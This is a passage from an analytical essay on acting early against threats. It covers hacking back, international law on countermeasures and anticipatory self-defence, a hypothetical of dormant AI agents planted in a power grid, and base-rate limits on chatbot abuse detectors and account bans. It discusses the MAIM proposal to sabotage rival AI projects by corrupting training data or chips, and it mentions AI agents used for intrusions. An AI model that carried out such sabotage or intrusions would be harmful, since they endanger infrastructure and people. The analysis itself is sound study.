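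A bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in August 2025 goes further. It would let the president issue letters of marque to private parties who pursue foreign cybercriminals. Governments once gave these licences to private ships to capture enemy vessels. Congress does not appear to have acted on the bill. Holders would have to post a bond, which would give them a reason to avoid mistakes, much like the duty to pay in *Vincent*, but it would protect a bystander abroad only if he could find out who disabled his server and claim against them. Supporters can fairly say that the police lack the staff to pursue most attackers, but that is a better argument for lending private experts to the police than for letting them choose targets, since a company paid by results has little reason to look for evidence that it is mistaken.

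### International law below the level of force

Officers who disable a server in another country may violate that country's sovereignty, meaning its exclusive authority over its own territory. States disagree about how far this applies online. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that no specific rule of international law prohibits a cyber operation merely because it enters another state's systems without consent. France and several other states think such a rule exists and that an operation can break it without causing physical damage. Japan also accepts that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty, so it needs a legal justification for its own operations abroad. The simplest justification is consent, which the other state can give in advance or by telephone.

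Without consent, a state may be able to rely on the law of countermeasures. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's breach of international law, to make that state stop or repair the harm. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The injured state must normally demand compliance first, its response must be proportionate, and it should choose reversible measures where possible. In urgent cases it may skip some of the preliminary steps.

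Countermeasures are poorly suited to preemption because they respond to a wrong that a state has already committed. Preparing a server for an attack may not yet breach any duty owed to the target, and the attacker may be a criminal with no connection to a government. Countermeasures are easier to justify if a hostile act has already occurred. If hackers working for a state have planted malware in a power company's network, the victim state can argue that the intrusion itself violated its sovereignty, and take a countermeasure that also prevents later sabotage. That argument depends on the disputed rule about sovereignty, and many states hold that international law does not forbid mere spying.

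The plea of necessity does not require an earlier wrong, or any wrong by the state whose territory the operation affects. Under the commission's articles, a state may rely on it only if its act is the sole way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, and the state pleading necessity must not have contributed to the danger. The expert panel whose 2024 report led to Japan's law thought necessity would be easier to use in practice than countermeasures.

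Suppose criminals have taken over a server in a third country and are about to shut down hospitals in Japan. Japan could not easily use a countermeasure against the third country, which may not know about the server. It could plead necessity for a brief operation to remove the malware, provided nobody in that country could act in time. The plea would fail if the local police were ready to disconnect the server, and probably also if a hospital there depended on it. Necessity would not cover an operation against a server that merely belonged to a suspicious network.

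The International Court of Justice considered imminence in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary had abandoned its part of the project because it feared damage to its water and environment. The court rejected Hungary's plea of necessity because the dangers were uncertain, but it accepted that a distant peril could be imminent if it was certain and inevitable. That leaves some room to act early on strong evidence. Malware hidden in a power network rarely meets this standard, because the people who put it there may never use it. Officials who go beyond these rules have to argue that the expected attack would justify self-defence, which has its own conditions.

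### What early takedown gains and risks

One reason to act early is that many criminals rely on the same tools and servers. Hundreds of them used Lumma Stealer, a program for stealing passwords, which infected more than 394,000 Windows computers between March and May 2025. Disabling about 2,300 web addresses hampered all its users at once, without anyone having to prove what each of them planned. A mistaken intrusion can also do little harm. If the FBI deletes a web shell, a file that lets hackers control a server remotely, from the wrong company's server, the company loses only a file it did not know about. Both factors lower the evidence needed to try a takedown, though its effect may not last.

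Bystanders change the sum. In the earlier calculation, acting has a cost only if the suspect is harmless, whereas people who share a server with a criminal lose their service even when the suspicion is correct. If *B* is the cost to them, acting does more good than harm only when

*p* × *H* > *B* + (1 − *p*) × *C*.

A takedown that prevents a thousand hours of damage but disrupts a thousand bystanders for an hour each is not worth doing, even if the suspicion behind it is certain. The problem in the No-IP case was more the harm to bystanders than any doubt about the botnets. A state or company planning a takedown should therefore have to find out who else uses the target, which it can often do by asking the host.

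AI makes it harder to tell who is behind an attack. A Russian espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 had broken into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers. In another case, criminals used an AI access key stolen from one victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks. A trace might have led to an innocent party, as with the stolen credentials in the Hugging Face breach. Investigators used to take sophisticated work as a sign that a state was behind it, but Anthropic no longer considers this reliable, because models now give individuals much of the same skill. Misattribution matters much more when a government takes a countermeasure against the state it blames than when officers only delete malware, which has to be removed whoever put it there.

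Like a ban, a takedown warns the attackers, and it may also ruin another country's investigation of the same server. But a takedown sometimes produces evidence. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Masada expected the site seized from Storm-2139 to provide evidence about the people behind it, and Microsoft later named four of them. Investigators can keep receiving some information by redirecting a domain to a server they control, but they usually stop receiving it if the machine is switched off.

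The remaining risk is retaliation, which does not always fall on the people who gave the order. After the seizure, members of Storm-2139 published the names, personal details and, in some cases, photographs of Microsoft's lawyers (Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025)). When the FBI moved against a botnet of more than 200,000 devices run by another Chinese group, Flax Typhoon, the hackers tried to stop the operation and failed (US Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*). A government that finds foreign officers in its servers can retaliate more forcefully than either group. It may also be unable to tell whether they came to delete malware or to prepare an attack, so officers have good reason to tell the host country what they did as soon as they safely can.

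## Anticipatory self-defence against another state

Countermeasures and pleas of necessity can excuse some hostile acts between states, but neither can justify armed force. To use force, a government needs either authorisation from the UN Security Council or a claim of self-defence. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether self-defence can start before the other side attacks.

### Article 51 and the *Caroline*

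Article 2(4) of the 1945 United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that acts in self-defence must report to the Council immediately.

Taken literally, the phrase "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51 of the UN Charter rules out striking first. Lawyers who would allow earlier action rely on the word "inherent" in the same article. They argue that the Charter preserved a right states already had, and that this right covered imminent attacks. Their main evidence is the correspondence between the United States and Britain over the British destruction of the steamboat Caroline in 1837.

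In December 1837 rebels against British rule in Canada held an island in the Niagara River, and an American steamer, the *Caroline*, was supplying them. On the night of 29 December a British force crossed to the American side, set fire to the ship and cut it loose above the falls. At least one man died. New York later arrested a Canadian, Alexander McLeod, on charges of arson and murder, and the British envoy protested in a letter printed in American newspapers (copy in Georgia Historic Newspapers). Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied in 1841 that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain also had to show that the raiders had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Britain accepted the test the following year and argued that the raid had met it.

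Lawyers have drawn two conditions from the letters. Necessity means that diplomacy and other means short of force would not stop the attack. Proportionality limits the force to what is needed to stop it. Imminence follows from necessity, because other means usually remain while an attack is still distant.

The *Caroline* incident is weaker authority for striking first than its fame suggests, because the rebels were already fighting when the British burned their supply ship in 1837, and no general rule then prohibited war. The test drawn from it has lasted because governments kept citing it.

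### How soon is soon enough

On the restrictive reading, a state may use force only once an armed attack has begun. The International Court of Justice tied self-defence to an armed attack in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), but it expressed no view on imminent attacks because neither side had raised the issue. The best argument for this reading is the risk of abuse, since any aggressor can say that it was about to be attacked, and nobody can verify that claim if the attack never happened. Its weakness is that a state may have to suffer a devastating first strike before it can respond. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein softened the rule by arguing that an attack begins when the attacker irrevocably commits itself. On his view, the United States could lawfully have sunk the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor.

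Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, wrote in *In larger freedom* (2005) that Article 51 of the UN Charter fully covers imminent threats, and he left more distant ones to the Security Council. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, opposed any such reinterpretation of the Charter. Annan's reading is now mainstream among legal commentators. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, a professor of military law, finds broad agreement that a state may act on clear evidence of an attack in the reasonably near future.

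Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to Britain's Foreign Office, published a more flexible test in 2012. He wrote it for attacks by armed groups such as al-Qaeda, which do not mass troops at a border. Five factors count towards imminence:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would be part of a continuing pattern
- the harm it would probably do
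- whether the state will have a later chance to act effectively with less harm to bystanders

One approach to anticipatory self-defence lets a state act without knowing where the attack will come or what form it will take, as long as it has a reasonable and objective basis for expecting one. Britain and the United States have both adopted it. Fear of a large enough disaster can make up for weak evidence on everything else, a flaw Steiker also found in proportionality as a limit on detention.

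The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, is the work of experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. Most of them favoured a "last feasible window of opportunity" test, under which a state may act when its enemy is clearly committed to an armed attack and the state will lose its chance to defend itself effectively unless it acts now. That moment can come long before the attack. People who invoke the test often forget that it requires the enemy to be committed to attacking.

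The US National Security Strategy of 2002, which President George W. Bush issued a year after the September 11 attacks, took the broadest view of anticipatory self-defence. It proposed adapting the idea of imminence to enemies who sought weapons of mass destruction, and acting "even if uncertainty remains" about the time and place of an attack. The strategy called this preemption, but using force before an attack is imminent is usually called prevention.

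### What states have done and claimed

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel made a last-window argument, saying that Iraq meant to build bombs and that a later raid would have spread radioactive material over the city. All 15 members of the Security Council, including the United States, voted for Resolution 487 (1981), which condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. The Council noted that Iraq had accepted international inspections and that the inspectors were satisfied with them, and said Iraq was entitled to redress. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, explained her country's vote on the narrow ground that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means.

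The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the best-known preventive war of recent times, but it is a poor legal precedent for preventive war. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, points out in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) that the United States did not tell the UN Security Council it was acting in preventive self-defence, but claimed that Iraq had broken the terms of a ceasefire resolution. The invading forces found no stockpiles of the weapons of mass destruction that had been cited as grounds for war.

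In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military leaders and nuclear scientists, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of the sites. The United States told the UN Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence, which means helping another state defend itself. Israel cited an approaching nuclear danger and an armed conflict that it said was already under way. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic called Israel's operation "almost certainly illegal", as Middle East Eye reported. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* defended the operation as a response to an imminent attack.

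Under Gill's test, a government must have persuasive evidence that the enemy can launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future, that it has taken concrete steps to prepare one, and that nothing else would prevent it. He saw no open sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack, and talks were still going on when the bombing started. Israel may have known more than it disclosed. Federica D'Alessandra told the International Bar Association that the last-window argument depended on whether Iran was assembling a weapon at that moment, and outsiders could not determine this from public evidence.

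On 28 February 2026 the two countries attacked Iran again, and the opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The United States wrote in its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* that any assessment of imminence must take account of Iran's conduct going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. Six weeks later the State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) argued instead that the United States did not need to show a new imminent attack before each operation, because an armed conflict with Iran had been going on since at least June 2025.

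Finucane replies convincingly in *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* that President Trump had announced the "Official END" of the June war, and that whether an armed conflict exists is a separate question from whether a state was entitled to start fighting. Russia had been in conflict with Ukraine since 2014, but that did not make its 2022 invasion lawful.

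Secretary of State Marco Rubio had briefly offered another argument, that the United States struck first because Israel was about to attack and Iran would retaliate against American forces. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) cites the scholar Eliav Lieblich's answer that a state can't claim to preempt the response to an attack it is helping to carry out. It also cites two Israeli scholars, Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, who had taken the nuclear threat seriously as a factor in 2025. They thought the 2026 case harder to make because the 2025 strikes had by all accounts set the nuclear programme back, which weakened the claim that another strike was urgent.

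The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026) defended the February attack as preemptive self-defence against an imminent threat. More than 100 international lawyers wrote that there was no evidence of an imminent threat, according to The Jerusalem Post. A ceasefire began on 8 April, but in July Iran complained to the Security Council of new large-scale American attacks, according to its state broadcaster, Press TV. In November, Iran's foreign minister was still arguing that future risks alone do not justify self-defence (EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes*).

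Governments that strike early seldom openly claim a right of prevention. They cite an old resolution or an unfinished war, or they say nothing, as Israel did after it destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. Gill concludes that no new right to bomb weapons programmes has emerged, because silence from other states is not acceptance. He is probably right about the law, but the argument that a strike is part of an ongoing conflict may weaken it more than the 2002 doctrine did. A government that uses this argument can avoid the question of imminence, and two states whose hackers attack each other every week could both use it.

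### When a cyber operation is an armed attack

A state has no right of self-defence against an operation that would not amount to an armed attack, however imminent it is. In *Nicaragua* the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks from lesser uses of force by their "scale and effects", and the Tallinn experts applied the same test to cyber operations. They agreed that an operation qualifies if it kills or seriously injures a number of people or causes significant physical damage. Spying, data theft and short interruptions of non-essential services do not qualify. The experts disagreed about whether crashing a stock exchange without causing physical damage would qualify. France has said that considerable economic damage can be enough. The United States does not distinguish armed attacks from lesser uses of force, and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use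 of force.

A cyberattack that cuts power may or may not count as an armed attack, depending on the harm it causes. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for a few hours, which on its own would not qualify under most readings of the law. A winter blackout that lasted for weeks and shut down hospitals would almost certainly be an armed attack.

### Dormant agents in a power grid

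Suppose the security service of a country, Arland, discovers AI agents in the control systems of its power grid. The agents mapped the network and have been inactive since. Engineers think the agents could black out ten million homes. Intelligence reports link the agents to the army of a hostile neighbour, Borland, but nobody knows what they have been instructed to do.

Arland can delete the agents from its own machines without invoking self-defence. If it wants to disable the servers in Borland that control the agents without causing physical damage, it can try to rely on countermeasures or necessity. The dispute over Article 51 arises if Arland considers something like a missile strike on the unit that runs the agents.

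| Position | Is a strike lawful while the agents are dormant? | Evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive reading | No | An attack that has begun and is grave enough to count as armed |
| Imminent attack | Only if Borland is about to activate them and Arland cannot remove or isolate them | Signs of a particular attack soon, and the failure of other means |
| Bethlehem's principles, if they apply to states | Possibly, if Borland has been attacking Arland and a blackout would be grave | A reasonable and objective basis for expecting an attack; its time and form may be unknown |
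| Last feasible window | Only if Borland has decided to attack and Arland is about to lose its last effective chance | Proof of the decision, and reasons why a later defence would fail |
| 2002 doctrine | Yes | Borland's hostility and its ability to do great harm |

In a similar case, the Tallinn experts thought a logic bomb, a program that goes off when a set condition occurs, could be an imminent attack if the condition was likely to occur, much like mines laid in a shipping lane. Malware that must be activated remotely gives its owner only the ability to attack until the owner decides to use it.

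An AI agent may fit neither description. Borland might have told its agents to cut the power if relations seriously worsen, and left them to judge when that is. Its government would then have decided to attack in some circumstances without deciding when. Arland could look for evidence in a captured agent, which may carry its instructions and notes in plain language. Such evidence would be much better than a guess about Borland's intentions, although an enemy can plant false notes and an agent can depart from its orders.

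The agents might also not belong to any army, like those that broke into Hugging Face. A state that found such agents in its power grid during a crisis could easily blame the wrong country. Arland should therefore need strong evidence of who controls the agents and what they will do. Even that evidence would not justify a strike if Arland's engineers could remove the agents from the grid in time. The case for force is strongest where the agents are too widespread to remove and Borland is visibly preparing for war.

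### Does machine speed widen the window?

If dormant agents can black out a country in seconds, nobody will have time to respond once they start. Defenders of early action conclude that the last chance to act comes before activation. They have a point, since Webster's test assumed an attack that people could see coming. But by this reasoning, as with account bans, every moment looks like the last chance. Early action therefore has to be limited by the requirement that the enemy has committed itself to attack, and the speed of its agents is not evidence of that commitment.

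An attack on Borland is less likely to be necessary against agents already in Arland's grid than against a missile battery, where destroying the launcher removes the threat. Agents that can act alone will still be in the grid after a missile has destroyed their headquarters, and the loss of contact may trigger them. If they need a signal from home, Arland can block it at its own border.

The defenders can and should work at machine speed too, because isolating a substation by mistake does little harm and engineers can reverse it. Automating the decision to strike back is more dangerous. Software that has only seconds to identify an attacker may misidentify it, and the software of the state wrongly struck may classify the response as a first strike. Webster excused a government that events had left with "no moment for deliberation", but a government that automates the decision has itself removed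 the time to deliberate.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

The most ambitious proposal for preemptive action in this field targets AI development. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state, and that everyone would be in danger if it lost control of the system. They expect rivals to fear both outcomes and disable the project before it succeeds. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

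*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants, then physical attacks on them, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. According to the paper, physical attacks are probably unnecessary. It also argues that states cannot easily escape the threat of sabotage, because underground data centres would take three to five times as long to build and a saboteur could still recruit insiders.

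The first objection concerns stability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) holds that a similar regime is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the nuclear comparison in 2025. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM threatens an attack on a rival's research.

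Sabotage would also be hard to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues count the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage because it hides the saboteur's work. But that unpredictability may also lead a laboratory to suspect a rival when an ordinary bug makes a training run fail, and its government may retaliate for an attack that never took place.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they are describing a situation that already exists, and deny advocating attacks. To make it safer, they propose that governments make the escalation ladder clear to each other, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs consumer services. They also argue that the alternatives are worse, since a voluntary pause without verification would collapse and a national crash programme would provoke the sabotage anyway. In a later article, Hendrycks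 and Adam Khoja answered critics who wanted clearer red lines by saying that deterrence has always worked with some ambiguity.

The description may be accurate, but a government that carried out the threat would still need a justification. Building a data centre is not an armed attack, and the Security Council's response to Osirak suggests that developing a dangerous capability is not one either. A state may have no effective defence once its rival has superintelligence, but the last-window argument still requires the rival to be committed to attacking, and a government that simply wants to lead in AI is not. If the fear is that the rival will lose control of its system, no state is planning an attack. A physical strike would therefore be lawful only under something like the 2002 doctrine. Covert sabotage that does no physical damage may fall below the threshold of force, but many states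 would regard it as a breach of sovereignty.

Resolution 487 also raises a problem for the proposal. The Council feared that bombing an inspected reactor would undermine the whole inspection system, and MAIM depends on inspections to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. If a state opened its data centres to inspectors and then lost one to sabotage, it would not open them again, and other states would keep inspectors out too.

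### Moral limits and accountability

The philosopher Michael Walzer thought Webster's test too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he allowed a state to strike first when its enemy has a manifest intent to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and when waiting would greatly increase the risk. His main example was Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, after Egypt had moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran. He rejected wars fought only to stop a rival from growing stronger. He later accepted the strike on Osirak, arguing in 2002 that the threat was not imminent but that immediate action was the only reasonable response. Under his original test, Borland's agents count as active preparation, but Arland would still have to show intent. Building a powerful AI model does not by itself show intent or active preparation.

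David Luban's *Preventive War* (2004) rejects a general right of preventive war because, if every state followed such a permissive rule, many pairs of rivals would gain a lawful reason to fight and an incentive to strike first. Luban makes an exception for rogue states, which combine a violent ideology and a record of aggression with a growing arsenal. He thinks imminence matters mainly as a sign of probability, and an attack from a rogue state can be highly probable without being imminent. This reasoning supports a state facing a proven aggressor, but not the advocates of sabotage, because the United States and China, each afraid that the other will reach superintelligence first, closely resemble the rivals his argument warns about.

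In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane accept that preventive force is sometimes justified and propose rules to hold governments accountable for using it. A state that wants to act must first present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial inquiry after it acts. If the inquiry finds the action unjustified, the state pays compensation or faces other penalties. If it finds the action justified, the Council members who opposed it bear some of the cost. If the Council blocks a well-founded proposal, the state could turn to a coalition of democracies under similar rules.

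The inquiry could establish whether the facts that the government relied on were true, but not whether an attack would have happened. In Iraq, the absence of weapons stockpiles would have counted heavily against the United States. In the example of the dormant agents, inspectors could examine copies of the agents, their instructions and the records linking them to Borland, if Arland had kept this evidence. The prospect of inspection would give Arland a reason to preserve the evidence and check it before acting.

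Powerful states have little reason to sign up. The scheme also applies only to governments that admit they want to use preventive force. The United States told the Council in 2026 that it was continuing an old war, and under that description it would have had nothing to submit.

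## How often suspicion is wrong

How often suspicion is wrong depends on how skilled the software and the reviewers are, and on how rare real attackers are. After a strike, an arrest or a ban, nobody can check what would have happened without it. People who favour early action assume that a careful reviewer can usually tell a threat from talk, while those who would wait for a crime doubt it. *Valle* supports the doubters, because two courts in that case could not tell the supposed plots from the fantasies.

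### Why rare threats produce false alarms

The base rate is the share of the people or systems being watched that are real threats. When it is very low, even a detector that rarely errs will flag mostly harmless ones, because there are so many of them. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose 120 of a chatbot's 1.2 billion users, one in ten million, are planning an attack. A detector catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags one harmless user in 10,000, so it flags 108 planners and about 120,000 harmless people. Human reviewers then keep 90 per cent of the true alarms and 0.1 per cent of the false ones, and the provider refers those cases to the police.

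| Stage | Planners | Harmless users | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | 1.2 billion | 0.00001% |
| After the detector | 108 | About 120,000 | 0.09% |
| After careful review | 97 | 120 | 45% |
| After review that keeps 1% of false alarms | 97 | 1,200 | 7.5% |

With careful reviewers, 45 per cent of referrals are correct and 23 users planning attacks are missed. The last row shows how easily that share can fall. It would also drop to about 7.5 per cent if only 12 users were planning attacks, or if the detector flagged one in every 1,000 harmless users.

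The reviewers' 0.1 per cent is probably the most optimistic of these assumptions. The software has already filtered out everyone who sounds harmless, so the reviewers see the 120,000 harmless people who sound most like killers. The reviewers also judge these people largely from the same text that misled the software.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example about fraud, in which a defence stops 90 per cent of attacks and lets 99.9 per cent of honest interactions through. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, 47.4 per cent of its interventions are against real attacks. Changing only the base rate can change that share more than tenfold. ROC AUC, a popular measure of accuracy, is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, so it does not depend on the base rate. A company could therefore quote one excellent score for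 a detector that works well on large bank transfers and badly on a whole chat service. The paper suggests checking only at high-value decision points, where attacks are more common. A provider could similarly look closely only at users who have both named a target and asked about weapons, although it would miss planners who have not done both.

### A rule for acting on a guess

How sure must a provider be before it acts? The earlier calculation gives a more useful answer with the chance of success written out separately. As before, *p* is the probability of a real threat. Let *W* be the harm of acting wrongly, *H* the harm feared and *e* the chance that acting prevents it. Acting does more good than harm when

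*p* > *W* / (*W* + *eH*).

Suppose a mistaken ban does 1 unit of harm (*W*), an attack does 1,000 (*H*), and a ban prevents an attack one time in ten (*e* = 0.1), since a banned attacker can often carry on without the chatbot. The threshold is then 1/101, or about 1 per cent. For a referral, suppose *W* is 50, because a mistaken referral can end in custody, and *e* is 0.5, because police can search a house and talk to the family. The threshold is then 50/550, or about 9 per cent. A referral is more likely to work but needs more evidence, because a mistaken one does much more harm. Both values of *e* are guesses until someone measures how often early action prevents an attack.

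In the example, only 0.09 per cent of the people the detector flags are planners. This is far below the threshold for a ban, so the provider should not let software close accounts by itself, even under a rule this favourable to action. After careful review, both a ban and a referral meet their thresholds. After the less careful review in the last row, a ban still meets its threshold but a referral does not.

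A batch of referrals that is 45 per cent right may combine some near-certain cases with others that have a 2 per cent chance of being real. The provider should not send the weak cases just because the strong ones raise the average, so the reviewer has to check whether each case passes the threshold.

At 9 per cent, a provider reports ten harmless people for every attacker, which reverses Blackstone's ratio. The objection that harmless people have a right to be left alone still stands. The rule also adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Maarten Sap and colleagues, 2019) found that models trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. If a violence detector had a similar fault, one group would receive most of the mistaken police visits, without changing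 the total. Novelists and people in crisis, who have reasons to write about killing, could also receive more than their share.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic's counts of banned accounts are one of the few series of figures that cover several years. The company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026.

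| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Critics and defenders of Anthropic can both mistake an overturn rate for an error rate. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, took the refusal of nine in ten appeals as a sign that the company would rather ban many innocent users than miss a guilty one. A defender could make the same mistake by citing the last column as evidence that 99.6 per cent of its bans are right.

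Only about 3.5 per cent of the users banned in early 2026 appealed. Many of the others presumably knew they had broken the rules, and spammers can open a new account faster than they can write an appeal. Some innocent users will also have given up or switched to a competitor. If every ban that nobody appealed was correct, about 0.37 per cent of all bans were wrong. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million of them were mistakes. The true figure could fall outside this range, because the staff who decide appeals also make mistakes.

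In a complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) says that OpenAI restored accounts after a mistaken mass suspension but left out people who had already appealed and lost. OpenAI's staff replied that his ban came a day earlier and that specialists had reviewed it, so it may not have been one of the mistakes. They also confirmed that support cannot reverse a final decision or start another review, which means that a ban upheld by mistake stays in the statistics as a correct one.

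These figures also don't measure how well Anthropic recognises dangerous people. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated policy violations, breaches of the company's terms and signing up from an unsupported location as reasons for a ban. Anthropic does not publish a breakdown by reason, so an unknown share of the 11.4 million bans were for location.

Anthropic does not appear to have explained the eightfold rise. It did broaden its stated grounds for a ban from the usage policy alone to include its terms and regional rules, but the broader description already applied to the 1.45 million bans of late 2025. User growth and stricter enforcement of the regional rules may each account for part of the rise. Repeat offenders also inflate the total. *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company told investors some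 users return through replacement accounts, so one person may be counted several times. The company also said it expanded its detection systems in August and September 2026, which was too late to affect these figures but could raise the next ones.

Appeals grew about as fast as bans, but successful appeals grew 25-fold. Automatic bans may have become less accurate, the appeals team may have become more lenient, or Anthropic may have reversed one batch of mistaken bans in bulk. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, and only the first would mean that suspicion was wrong more often.

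### How accurate the detectors are

In published tests, detectors rarely come near the one-in-10,000 error rate in the example. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a system that missed only two scams in a test of 278 conversations. It wrongly flagged four of the 150 harmless ones, or 2.7 per cent, though with so small a sample the true rate could be from 1 to 6.7 per cent. All four were exchanges with someone who had reached a wrong number. That error rate is good for a system that only warns its user, but a provider that referred people to the police at the same rate would report about 32 million harmless users out of 1.2 billion.

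Tests also count conversations, whereas a ban or a referral affects a person. If each user has 100 conversations a year, and a detector may wrongly flag no more than one harmless user in 10,000 over that year, it may wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in a million. By the statistical rule of three, testers who find no errors in *n* cases can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that the detector meets the limit, they would need to test it on three million harmless conversations without a single false alarm.

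A detector can score well and still raise too many false alarms to be useful. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested whether language models could use an invented company's records to identify employees who posed a threat. Two of the models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, got the same F1 score of 0.80, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its accusations that are right. But DeepSeek had a false alarm rate of 2.1 per cent and singled out three people, while Llama had a rate of 81.3 per cent and singled out 41. Newer models would probably do better, but a buyer still couldn't tell from the F1 score alone how often a model raises false alarms.

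Mental health services have had the same problem with real users. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with a mental health chatbot. A language model judged each conversation four times, and at first a single alarm sent it to a clinician. The clinicians could not keep up with the false positives, so from December the researchers required three alarms. In effect, they let the number of available clinicians determine how much risk to accept, and a provider with too few reviewers may do the same without saying so.

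The researchers also tried to measure missed cases by having clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the software's ratings. By the rule of three, finding no missed case in 600 shows only that the rate is probably below 0.5 per cent, which would still allow 100 missed conversations in 20,000.

Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, knows of no validated method for predicting at scale, outside clinical settings, whether someone intends to harm themselves. Language models respond well when a user states a plan openly but inconsistently to vaguer hints. In one test, a chatbot treated a remark about wondering about death as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Violence towards others is much rarer than suicidal thoughts, so developers have fewer examples of it to train on.

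### Predicting violence

Psychiatrists and courts were predicting violence long before anyone used software to do it, and with far more information about each person. Normally nobody can check their predictions, because a person they judge dangerous stays locked up. An exception followed *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), in which the US Supreme Court found that New York had unlawfully kept a man in a hospital for the criminally insane after his sentence ended. The state then moved 967 people in similar positions to ordinary psychiatric hospitals.

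The sociologist Henry Steadman and his colleagues followed the patients for four years. About a fifth assaulted someone, and about 3 per cent behaved so dangerously that the state sent them back to a secure hospital. The officials who had held them all as dangerous were wrong about most of them. These figures somewhat overstate how often such predictions are wrong, because many of the patients were middle-aged by then and ordinary hospitals still supervised them. But almost no other evidence shows what people did when nobody acted on the prediction.

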